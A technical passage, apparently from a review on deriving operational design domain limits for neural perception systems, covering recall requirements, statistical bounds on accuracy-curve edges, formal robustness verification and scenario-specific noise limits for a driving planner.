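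A missing alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The machine-learning component's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or 1 in 5,000.

The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The number 12 follows from the aircraft's speed and braking, the pilot's reaction time, and the distance at which the network must detect the sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during a 3-second reaction and needs about 20 more to stop. That leaves 19 of the required 85 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to process the images.

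The component fails if the network misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The table gives the result for several values of recall, the share of images containing a sign in which the network detects it, which is 1 − *p*.

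| Recall per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00005% |
| 0.90 | 0.005% |
| 0.876 | 0.02% (the allowance) |
| 0.85 | 0.07% |
| 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 3.9% |

The network needs a recall of at least 0.876, and Pai requires 0.9 in testing to leave some margin. A tester could plot recall against brightness, draw a horizontal line at 0.9, and find the edges of the zone where the curve crosses the line.

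The required recall depends on the rest of the system as well as on the safety objective. If the component needed 7 detections to confirm a sign, the formula would give a required recall of about 0.92. If it needed only 5, about 0.83 would be enough, and the brightness zone would widen without any change to the network. Requiring fewer detections would also make false alarms more likely, which Pai's derivation does not yet cover.

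It does not cover robustness to altered inputs either. Pai proposes that future work divide the total permitted error between failures caused by abnormal inputs and all other failures. Averaging the miss rate across brightness levels needs care, because the component's probability of missing a sign rises much faster than the network's probability of missing an image. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in daylight and 30% at dusk, and one taxi operation in ten takes place at dusk. The average miss rate is 7.5%, well within the requirement. But the component misses 3.9% of signs at dusk, which brings its overall rate to about 0.4%, 19 times the allowance. The network therefore has to meet the required level at every brightness in the zone.

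The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses it once will often miss it again. In an extreme case, the network could detect 90% of signs in all 12 images and never detect the other 10%. Its recall would be 0.9, and the component would fail on 10% of signs, 500 times the allowance.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the formula serves only to set the requirements, while verification must use realistic sequences. Such verification helps only if it includes the probability of missing a whole sign. Testing recall per image would not reveal the dependence between images, which darkness increases by affecting all 12 at once. A tester who wants a reliable edge should plot both recall and the share of missed signs against brightness.

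### Sampling error at an edge

The accuracy at each degree comes from a limited number of images, so the edge has a margin of error too. One cautious approach is to require that the lower bound of the accuracy reaches the level. The one-sided 95% lower bound is *A* − 1.645√(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*), using the normal approximation. With 1,000 images, the imaginary classifier gives these results near its edges:

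| *k* | Accuracy | Lower bound | Shown to reach 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.758 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.895 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.928 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.906 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.821 | No |

Interpolating between the lower bounds narrows the acceptable zone from 0.585–1.45 to about 0.63–1.41. If the engineer accepts only tested degrees, the zone is 0.8–1.4. The degree *k* = 0.6 is excluded despite its measured accuracy of 0.91, but it would pass with the same accuracy on about 2,200 images.

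A required level close to the plateau makes the problem much worse. If the application needed 0.94, the measured accuracies would give a zone from 0.8 to 1.2. But the lower bound is only 0.939 even at *k* = 1, so 1,000 images are too few to show that the model meets the required level at any *k*.

Pai calculates how many images are needed to meet a stricter standard, keeping the measured error within 0.012 of the true error with 99.9% probability. An inequality that holds for any distribution requires 26,393 independent images, a figure Pai calls pessimistic. The normal approximation gives about 6,800 for the same tolerance. The tester can reuse these images at every degree of a brightness sweep.

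The direction of the test determines how sample size affects the limit. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* places the limit of human vision where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount. With few participants, only a large drop is significant, so the limit falls at a strong perturbation. More participants would make smaller drops detectable and move the limit inwards. Under the lower-bound rule, a small sample gives a narrow zone and more data can widen it, which is the right incentive for a safety limit. The paper also reports its brightness limits inconsistently, giving 0.8 and 0.86 in the text but 0.87 for both in the table.

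### Bootstrap intervals and fitted curves

Instead of a bound on accuracy, the tester can calculate an interval for the edge itself by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 test images, with replacement, keeping each image's results at all degrees together.
2. Recalculate the curve and find its edges with the same rule as before.
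3. Repeat this many times and sort the edges. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

*Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* uses these percentiles with 10,000 repeats for thresholds in human vision. In *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*, each repeat instead draws a new number of correct answers separately for each stimulus level. Separate draws would be wrong for a model tested on the same images at every degree, because an image that fails at one degree is more likely to fail at the next.

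For the imaginary classifier, a bootstrap should give a dark edge between about 0.56 and 0.64 and a bright edge between about 1.41 and 1.49, if images that fail at one degree also fail further out. The dark interval extends 0.03 outwards from the estimate of 0.585 but 0.06 inwards, because the curve is flatter on the inner side and a small error in accuracy moves the edge further there. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function II*, recommend a version of the bootstrap that corrects the percentiles for bias and for lopsided distributions like this one.

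A tester can also fit a smooth curve to all the degrees and read the edge from that. A common choice in psychophysics is

*A*(*k*) = *c* + (1 − *c* − λ)/(1 + e^(−(*k* − α)/β))

where *c* is the accuracy of guessing, α is the position of the slope and β is its width. The lapse rate λ is the share of errors that remain even when the stimulus is easy. For a model, it corresponds roughly to the error rate on unaltered images. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* reports that leaving it out made a few thresholds artificially large.

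With *c* = 0.10, λ = 0.05, α = 0.203 and β = 0.136, this formula comes within 0.01 of all five dark-side accuracies of the imaginary classifier and crosses 0.90 at *k* = 0.58, almost the same edge as the straight line gave. A fitted curve smooths out random variation, but this one can only rise with *k*, so it would also smooth out a real dip.

### Testing outward from *k* = 1

A lower bound with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of degrees tested. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of at least one false pass in *n* independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^*n*, where δ is the error rate of each test. If a model were just short of the required level at nine degrees, the probability of at least one false pass would be 37% with a 5% error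 rate per test.

One solution is to test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (2021) calls this fixed sequence testing, and each test can use the full 5%. For brightness, the tester starts at *k* = 1 and works outwards. A degree passes if its lower bound reaches the required level. Once a degree fails, the tester accepts none beyond it, whatever their results.

The tester can wrongly accept a degree only if the first degree in the sequence where the true accuracy is too low passes its test, because otherwise the sequence ends there or earlier. That degree has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of any wrong acceptance is also at most 5%. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on power grids, gives this proof and notes that it holds however the tests depend on one another.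 It therefore applies to a brightness sweep, where every test uses the same images.

The tester needs two sequences of tests for the imaginary classifier, one towards darker images and one towards brighter ones. To keep the total risk at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for each, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 in the lower bound. The bounds at 0.8 and 1.4 are then 0.925 and 0.903, so the zone from 0.8 to 1.4 still passes. The guarantee covers only the tested brightness levels. Accepting the levels between them also requires assuming that accuracy doesn't dip there.

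### Refining the grid

The gap between 0.6, which fails, and 0.8, which passes, is wide enough to explore. Testing 0.7 and then the middle of whichever half contains the edge reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.025 in three runs. With 1,000 images, there is little reason to go further because the sampling error of the edge is already larger than 0.025. If accuracy at *k* = 0.65 matched the interpolated value of 0.9175, its one-sided 95% lower bound would be 0.903, and the zone could extend to 0.65.

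Fixed sequence testing requires the tester to choose the degrees and their order before seeing any results. Refining the grid around an edge violates this requirement, because the tester has used earlier results to choose the new degrees. The safest solution is to locate the edge roughly with one set of images and then run the final sequence on another.

Halving the gap also assumes that the curve crosses the required level only once. Pettersen and Zhu note that such a binary search would be more efficient than their equal steps if failures always continued at higher strengths, but they could not assume this.

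### Curves that recover after a dip

Some curves, such as the uneven one that Chen and Chung measured, fall below the required level and then rise above it again. With a required level of 83%, their network fails at *k* = 1.5, passes at 1.75 and fails again at 2.0. A tester who looked only for the outermost passing degree would put the edge beyond 1.75 and include the failure at 1.5 in the zone.

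Stopping at the first failure avoids this, but it can make the zone too small. A dip may come from chance in sampling or a fault in the software that alters the images, as in the snow test where every detector's confidence dropped at the mildest strength. The tester should check a suspicious dip with more images or another operator before accepting the narrower limit.

A second acceptable range may also be real. *Learn then Test* allows a tester to start sequences at several points, provided that the sequences share the permitted error. The tester has to choose these points in advance, so an unexpected second peak would need confirmation on new images. Even a confirmed second range would be awkward to use, because a vehicle driving into the dusk would have to pass through the unacceptable range to reach it.

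### Edges beyond the last tested degree

If accuracy is still above the required level at the end of the sweep, the curve gives only a limit for the edge. The imaginary classifier has an accuracy of 0.52 at *k* = 0.2, so its 50% point is below 0.2. Extending the last segment would put it at about 0.185, but no measurement supports that value, and the curve may level off before reaching 50%. The tester should report the edge as "below 0.2" and extend the declared zone no further than the last passing degree.

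*Recovery of depth perception in adults with abnormal binocular vision* describes the same difficulty with human observers. Their ability to judge depth improves and then worsens as the difference between the two eyes' images grows, so each curve has a lower and an upper threshold. The experiment included too few large differences to estimate some of the upper thresholds reliably.

The tester can sometimes extend the sweep, but the strongest level may have been chosen for a reason. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance, uses five levels and, like Lambertenghi and colleagues, sets the strongest just below the point where people can no longer interpret the scene. A system that passes at that level has no measured edge, although it has passed over the whole range in which a person could drive. A sweep can also start too high to locate an edge. For perturbations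 that move across the image, the mildest level is already 20% opaque, so an edge below 20% would appear only as a failure at the first level.

### Two zones or three

With two zones, the model's output is either usable or not. This is easy to check in operation and involves only one required level. A third, degraded zone makes sense if the system can respond to it, for instance by slowing down or relying more on another sensor.

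*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises an argument by Colwell and colleagues for such an intermediate state. If a sensor fault shortens the distance at which a vehicle can detect objects, the vehicle need not end its journey at once, because it may still be able to complete it within a smaller set of conditions, which they call a restricted operational domain. Their example is a vehicle fault, but similar reasoning applies when poor light reduces what a working camera can detect.

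Both thresholds need a justification. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) divides the uncertainty of a simulated walking robot into three zones. It recommends setting the lower threshold above the 95th percentile of the values recorded in undisturbed operation. It sets the upper threshold at 0.5 because average uncertainty was 0.332 under one kind of disturbance and 0.496 under a combination. These thresholds separate familiar from unfamiliar behaviour, but they do not directly limit the number of errors. The robot's walking collapsed under the combination, even though average uncertainty was slightly below the upper threshold.

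In Pai's example, an accuracy band from 0.80 to 0.90 would be hard to justify on its own as a degraded zone for the alert. At a recall of 0.80, the component misses about 20 times as many signs as allowed. The band would be acceptable only if something else compensated for the missed signs, such as a lower taxiing speed that gave the network more images.

Measuring three zones also takes more data, because the tester has to locate four edges instead of two. The dark degraded band of the imaginary classifier is only about 0.15 wide, while the 95% interval for its inner edge is about 0.08 wide. If the tester uses only tested degrees and one-sided 95% lower bounds, the classifier is rated acceptable from 0.8 to 1.4 and degraded at 0.6 and 1.6. Accuracy is clearly below 0.90 at 1.6, but it may well be above 0.90 at 0.6, and more images could move that degree into the acceptable zone.

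## Finding the limit for a single input by search or proof

A zone edge is read from an average curve. At *k* = 0.6, the curve shows that the imaginary classifier classifies about 91% of its test images correctly, but not which images it gets wrong or how close the rest are to failing. An engineer can find this out by measuring each image's *failure degree*, which is the degree closest to the nominal condition at which the model's output is wrong. If the model first misclassifies a photograph at *k* = 0.47 as the photograph darkens, the photograph's failure degree on the dark side is 0.47. It has another failure degree on the bright side. A photograph that the model already gets wrong at *k* = 1 has a failure degree of 1.

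### From failure degrees to the accuracy curve

Suppose that failures persist, so that a model which gets an image wrong at one degree also gets it wrong at every darker one. The dark side of the accuracy curve then follows directly from the failure degrees of the *N* test images:

*A*(*k*) = (number of images with a failure degree below *k*)/*N*

Based on its accuracies, the imaginary classifier misclassifies 50 of its 1,000 images at *k* = 1, 10 more by 0.8, 30 more by 0.6, 130 more by 0.4 and 260 more by 0.2. It misclassifies the remaining 520 only in darker conditions or not at all.

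If some images fail and then recover as *k* decreases, the formula no longer holds. Accuracy at *k* = 0.4 then includes images that the model got wrong at 0.7 but gets right at 0.4, so the share of images that never fail between 1 and 0.4 is lower than that accuracy.

Recovery also defeats bisection, the quickest way to search for a failure degree. Take an image with these results:

| *k* | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
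|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Bisection starts with a right answer at brightness 1.0 and a wrong one at 0.2, then tests the middle. The output at 0.6 is right, so the search moves to the darker half. It finds a wrong answer at 0.4 and a right one at 0.5, and places the limit between them. But the model also fails at 0.8, which the search never tested.

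Such recoveries can happen in a ReLU network. If brightness changes by adding a constant to every pixel, without clipping, each logit is a piecewise linear function of that constant, with bends where neurons switch on or off. The correct class can stop having the highest logit and then regain it, several times. Testing every degree in order would find the failure in the table but miss any failure that begins and ends between two tested degrees.

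### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification checks a whole range of brightness changes at once. The engineer gives a program the network, one image and the range, and the program tries either to prove that no change in the range alters the output or to find a counterexample, meaning a change that does. By contrast, testing a random subset of inputs can disprove robustness but cannot prove it, as MathWorks' *Verification of Neural Networks* explains.

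Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) covers these methods and defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A stability property in closed form is used to check whether the variation stays under a threshold, and one in open form is used to find the largest stable domain. For one correctly classified image and one brightness parameter, finding that domain amounts to finding the failure degree. A stability criterion is the decision rule that goes with the property. For example, an engineer could require the predicted class to stay the same for every brightness shift up to 0.1, on at least 95% of the correctly classified test images.

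According to ISO/IEC, the result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. The answer can be inconclusive even when the output never changes. Suppose a network compares two pixels with values of 0.6 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a runway marking if the difference exceeds 0.2. A brightness shift *b* between −0.1 and 0.1 changes both pixels equally, so the difference stays at 0.3 and the network still reports a marking.

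The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each value separately. The pixels lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.4], so the method bounds their difference by [0.1, 0.5]. That range includes values below 0.2, so the method cannot prove that the output is stable. The range is too wide because the method treats the pixels as if one could brighten while the other darkened. A tighter method keeps *b* in the calculation, which gives a difference of (0.6 + *b*) − (0.3 + *b*) = 0.3 and proves that the output is stable.

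Other programs continue by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Splitting can eventually decide every query for a ReLU network, but *n* undecided neurons can produce up to 2^*n* cases, so the program may run out of time.

### Brightness queries on a runway-object classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues applied such a program, Marabou, to a prototype neural network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. They verified only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network classified correctly, so any change of class was an error.

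They represented brightness by adding one input neuron, *b*, and connecting it to every pixel with a weight of 1. Each query tested whether any *b* between −β and β changed the class. The table gives the brightness-only results for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the time limit.

| Largest shift β | Counterexample found | Proved stable | Images whose first failure lies in this step |
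|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 1,073 (97.8%) | 24 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 1,044 (95.2%) | 29 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 1,013 (92.3%) | 31 |
| 0.4 | 109 | 988 (90.1%) | 25 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 958 (87.3%) | 30 |

The last column gives the distribution of failure degrees in steps of 0.1, with both directions combined. The failures are spread almost evenly, so there is no single shift at which this network starts to fail on many images.

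Bisection is valid here because each range contains all the smaller ones. A counterexample at *b* = 0.08 refutes the query for β = 0.1 and for every larger β, even if the network is correct again at *b* = 0.15. A proof for β = 0.5 also holds for every smaller β. Elboher and colleagues used bisection for contrast. With nine ranges per image, they needed only 3,915 calls to Marabou for 1,145 images, about 3.4 per image.

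For brightness combined with noise, the search uses a grid of six brightness ranges and five noise ranges. It starts at the smallest brightness range and the largest noise range. After a counterexample, it marks all larger brightness ranges at that noise range as refuted and moves to the next smaller noise range. After a proof, it marks all smaller noise ranges at that brightness range as proved and moves to the next larger brightness range. Each query moves the search one step along one side of the grid, so the number of queries grows with the lengths of the sides rather than the area. Marabou ran 13,231 queries, about 12 per image, and the other 59% of the results followed from those queries.

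The network was far more sensitive to noise. When every pixel could vary independently by up to 0.05, Marabou found counterexamples for 325 images, proved only 235 stable, and left the rest undecided. With variation up to 0.1, it found 829 counterexamples. These are worst cases, because the solver searches for the most harmful pattern across 1,024 pixels. Random sensor noise would rarely produce such a pattern, so these results don't show that a grainy camera image is more dangerous than a dark one.

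The brightness encoding adds *b* without clipping. Elboher and colleagues give a mean pixel value of 0.2585, so if the scale runs from 0 to 1, a shift of −0.5 takes most pixels below 0. A stored photograph would turn largely black at that shift, but the network in the proof still receives every difference between the pixels. The 87.3% at β = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about real photographs. The results for small shifts are more useful because few pixels would clip.

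### Certifying a detector's box

An object detector's predicted box can move off the object while the predicted class stays correct. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, therefore require the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to stay above 0.5 for every change in the range. Overlap is again measured as a share of the area the two boxes jointly cover. Their method, later called VerifIoU, first uses an existing tool to calculate an interval for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. It then finds the lowest overlap that any box within those intervals could have with the true box.

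Suppose a true box runs from 0 to 10 horizontally, and the predicted box has the correct height, a left edge between 0 and 2, and a right edge between 9 and 11. Ordinary interval arithmetic combines the smallest shared width, 7, with the largest predicted width, 11, and gives a lowest overlap of 7/(10 + 11 − 7) = 0.5. This is too low, because no single box has both widths. Cohen and colleagues show that overlap falls as any coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box must have each coordinate at an end of its interval. Checking those combinations gives the correct minimum, 0.7, for a box from 2 to 9.

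The test used a small network with three convolutional layers and about 40 synthetic images of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather. The table gives the share of boxes certified with the tightest first step, CROWN, which tracks how values depend on the input.

| Perturbation | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness shift | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
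| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

These ranges are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.008 is about two of the 256 grey levels, which nobody would notice. At that shift, the method failed to certify a third of the boxes. The detector may still handle those boxes correctly, because the bounds may be too loose, as the difference between the last two columns shows. With plain interval propagation in the first step, the method certified no boxes.

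A complete landing system needs a second network to find the runway's corners inside the box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with a separate study of such a network. Their detector's boxes were all certified up to a brightness shift of 0.002, but the corner network was certified only up to 0.00005, so the whole system could be certified only up to the smaller value.

### Progress on larger networks

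An annual competition compares verification tools on common hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines the dependency-tracking bounds of CROWN with case splitting. The benchmarks include VGG-16, which is much larger than the Airbus prototype, though a tool can enter a benchmark without solving most of its queries.

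The 2026 competition also introduced a query language that can express nonlinear operations. Elboher and colleagues could not combine contrast with noise, because their solver could not handle the product of two unknowns, here the contrast factor and the noisy pixel value. The new language can express that combination, but solving the query may still take too long.

*LipSSD* (2026) notes that formal verification does not yet apply to large object detection models. One alternative is median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes medians of the results. It guarantees the boxes and classes of this smoothed detector for any change to the image within a fixed Euclidean distance. This distance limit suits brightness poorly because a uniform shift changes every pixel. In a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, a distance of 1 allows a uniform shift of only 0.0023.

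Rounding limits the precision of any failure degree. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while a network in use rounds at every step, so its result near a boundary can depend on the software. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers recalculated each output in one fixed environment and gave a separate status to counterexamples that held only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

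### Nearest failures among discrete inputs

Unlike brightness, which can change almost continuously, a sentence can change only by whole words or characters. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, extend the idea of a failure degree to such inputs. For an original input *t*, the minimal distance to failure, Δ, is the distance to the nearest variant on which the model fails. All variants closer than Δ form the safe zone. The maximal safe distance, ∇, is the distance to the furthest variant that passes and has no failing variant closer to *t*. The two distances are equal for continuous inputs, but ∇ can be smaller for discrete ones because there may be no variants between the last success and the first failure. Paul, Zhu and Bayley average both distances over many inputs to measure a model's robustness.

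Their algorithm generates variants of *t* and tests them in order of distance, nearest first, until one fails. If none fails, it generates more. This works even if failures don't persist at greater distances, so it avoids the bisection error described above. However, the generated variants must include every variant up to the distance of the first failure.

Paul and colleagues applied it to 900 Java programming tasks, replacing words in each description with words of similar meaning. A variant failed if the program generated from it behaved differently from the one generated from the original description. On average, the four models failed after two or three words had changed, each replaced by roughly its second or third nearest neighbour in meaning. The models were less robust on complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading. The search needed 14 or 15 queries per task on average,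 but generating tests and running the programs took about 350 seconds per query.

The models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon, all old by 2026. The significance tests do not support the abstract's claim of a confident ranking of all four. With the most discriminating distance measure, Gemini Pro did better than the other three and Codex did better than Falcon, but the tests could not separate Llama2 from either Codex or Falcon.

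The list of variants also seems incomplete. With five possible replacements per word, a 17-word description has 85 variants with one word changed and 3,400 with two. The experiment generated 236 variants per task on average, although it allowed up to five changes. It may therefore have missed some failures closer to the original description, in which case the models are less robust than the averages suggest.

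### Guarantees and costs

| Method | What it guarantees for one input | Main weakness | Cost in these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing chosen degrees | The output at those degrees | Misses failures between them | One run per degree |
| Bisection on single degrees | A switch between right and wrong in the final gap | Can skip an earlier failure | 3 runs after testing both ends |
| Testing every variant, nearest first | The first failure | Needs a complete list | 14 or 15 queries per coding task |
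| Proof from bounds alone | No failure in the range, if the proof succeeds | Often inconclusive | Small networks and very narrow ranges |
| Proof with case splitting | No failure in the range, or a counterexample | Can run out of time | 70 to 84 seconds per brightness proof on average |

For brightness alone, testing every variant is often the best choice. An 8-bit image has only 255 whole-number shifts from −127 to 127, about the range that Elboher and colleagues covered. Multiplication by *k* has more possible results, but rounding limits darkening to fewer than 33,000 different images. A tester can run a small network on all of them, with clipping included, using the same arithmetic as the system will use in operation. Proof becomes worthwhile when noise is added. If each of 1,024 pixels can take 25 values, there are 25^1024 possible images, too many to test. Even then, searching for a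 counterexample first saves time, because the prover only has to run on images for which the search finds none.

A proof for one image does not extend to others, so an operational design domain still needs statistics. The 1,044 images that were proved stable for shifts up to 0.2 make up 77.8% of the runway classifier's full test set. Without clipping, accuracy on that set therefore cannot fall below 77.8% at any shift in this range. For new images from the same source, the figure has a 95% interval of about ±2.2 percentage points if the test images are independent. But the images come from taxiing videos, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

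## Limits that depend on the scenario and on other conditions

A response curve averages over a whole test set, so a limit read from it can be too strict for some kinds of image and too loose for others. A sweep of one property also keeps every other property at its nominal value, but in real conditions the other properties are rarely all nominal.

### Noise limits for a driving planner

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured separate limits for several driving situations. The two NVIDIA researchers tested Alpamayo R1, the path planner from their earlier paper, *Lost in Fog*. The model has 10 billion parameters. It predicts 64 points along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking."

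The test used 1,996 recorded clips, first unaltered and then with each of eight perturbations, for a total of 15,968 pairs of clip and perturbation. The perturbations were random noise of strength σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70, brightness factors of 0.4 and 1.6, and light and dense fog. The error is the mean distance between the predicted points and the car's actual path. The noise limit is the highest σ at which the mean error stays below 1.15 times the error on unaltered images.

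For all clips together, the limit is σ = 50. They then calculated limits for the 1,558 clips that fit one of seven situations.

| Situation | Clips | Error on unaltered images | Noise limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
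| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Nudging right, as around a parked car | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30–70 |

In four of the six situations with at least 30 clips, the measured limit is 70, the strongest noise tested, so the true limit may be higher. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is stricter than necessary for those four. They suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles have enough contrast to remain visible in heavy noise, whereas nudging around a parked car requires the planner to locate lane boundaries to the centimetre. This explanation is plausible, but they have only seven clips of nudging.

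### How firm the differences are

Every interval in the table contains both 50 and 70, so none of the situations clearly differs from the pooled limit. The limit was 70 in 97.5% of bootstrap resamples for right turns, 86.6% for passing, 58.0% for intersections and 56.2% for stop signals. The right-turn result is the most consistent across resamples, but it comes from only 40 clips. The planner's error on those clips was also lower with noise than without, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj call a small-sample artefact.

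The grid is also coarse, with limits of only 10, 30, 50 or 70, so a tiny difference in error can move a limit by 20. On the 1,558 classified clips, the pooled error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, five millimetres over the budget of 2.209, so σ = 70 failed. Interpolating between the tested values of σ would put the pooled limit just below 70 and remove most of the gap.

The relative budget also allows more error where the planner is already less accurate. It permits an extra 0.20 metres for lane keeping, 0.37 for stop signals and 0.47 for right turns. At σ = 50, the planner's lane-keeping error is still below 1.51 metres, much less than its error at stop signals on unaltered images. These allowances don't fully explain the differences between the scenarios' limits, because passing has an allowance of only 0.23 metres but a limit of σ = 70.

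To use separate limits, the car must recognise its situation in the same noisy images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj take the labels from the data set's metadata. Their *Lost in Fog*, which used the same clips, describes labels drawn from the explanations for unaltered images. If a car had to rely on the planner's explanations, noise could change the explanation and so the limit the car applies.

### How severe the failures are

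A limit on mean error doesn't show how large individual failures are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore measured how far each perturbation moved the predicted path. They calculated this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared displacements of all 64 points, so a shift of 1 metre at every point gives a distance of 8 metres.

The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs. The mean distance was 21.8 metres in those pairs and 4.1 metres in the rest. The distance barely depended on how much of the wording changed. A mixture of bell curves fitted to the distances in the changed pairs gave six severity bands. The two most severe bands have mean distances of 76.0 and 124.2 metres, equivalent to shifting every point by about 9.5 and 15.5 metres.

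The table gives the share of changed explanations in those two bands. The first and last columns follow from the published counts.

| Situation | Pairs with a changed explanation | Changed pairs in the two worst bands | All pairs that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 26.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 39.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 36.2% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Stop signal | 24.9% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
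| Intersection | 35.6% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Right turn | 27.5% | 6.8% | 1.9% |

Stop signals thus have a looser noise limit than lane keeping but four times the share of severe changes. A wrong decision to stop or proceed moves the path a long way, while a lane-keeping error is usually a small drift. Priyadershi and Frtunikj add that failures at stop signals and intersections are rare. The counts don't support this for intersections, where explanations changed more often than in lane keeping.

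They propose recording two values for each situation, a noise limit and the share of severe changes, and setting a maximum for both. This would distinguish passing from stop signals, which have the same noise limit. They don't specify what the maximum share should be.

However, the two values describe different conditions. The limit applies to noise alone, while the severity share pools all eight perturbations. Fog increased the error most in the stop-signal and passing scenarios, so some of the 11.8% may come from fog. The distance is also measured between the new path and the planner's original prediction, and a changed path can be just as close to the true one.

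The six bands are also unlikely to be distinct kinds of failure. Their shares fall steadily, from 35% in the mildest to 1% in the worst, and fitting one smooth distribution with a long tail often takes several bell curves. The comparison between situations doesn't depend on the bands being distinct, since a simple cut-off, such as 60 metres, would work too.

The pooled error was 2.06 metres at both *k* = 0.4 and *k* = 1.6, below the budget of 2.30 metres. If the error rises steadily as brightness moves away from its original level in either direction, the edges of the domain lie beyond those values. However, the error was measured at only two altered levels, too few to establish this or to plot a response curve. At *k* = 0.4, more than half of the predicted paths moved by over 5 metres on the combined measure, although the mean error rose by only 0.05 metres.

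### A box whose corners fail

Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied one perturbation at a time, but a camera at dusk often produces an image that is dark, noisy and blurred. Suppose the imaginary classifier from the earlier sections, which must reach an accuracy of 0.90, has these accuracies for combinations of brightness and blur.

| *k* | No blur | 1 pixel of blur | 2 pixels of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
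| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Varying brightness alone gives a lower limit of *k* = 0.6, and varying blur alone gives a limit of 2 pixels. Declaring both ranges makes the operational design domain a box that contains all nine settings, but the model fails at three of them.

The darkest, most blurred corner would fail even if the two losses only added up. Darkening and blur each lower the score by 0.04, which would leave 0.87. The measured score is 0.78 because the two conditions also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The other two failures come entirely from interaction, since adding the separate losses would leave exactly 0.90 in both, which is enough to pass.

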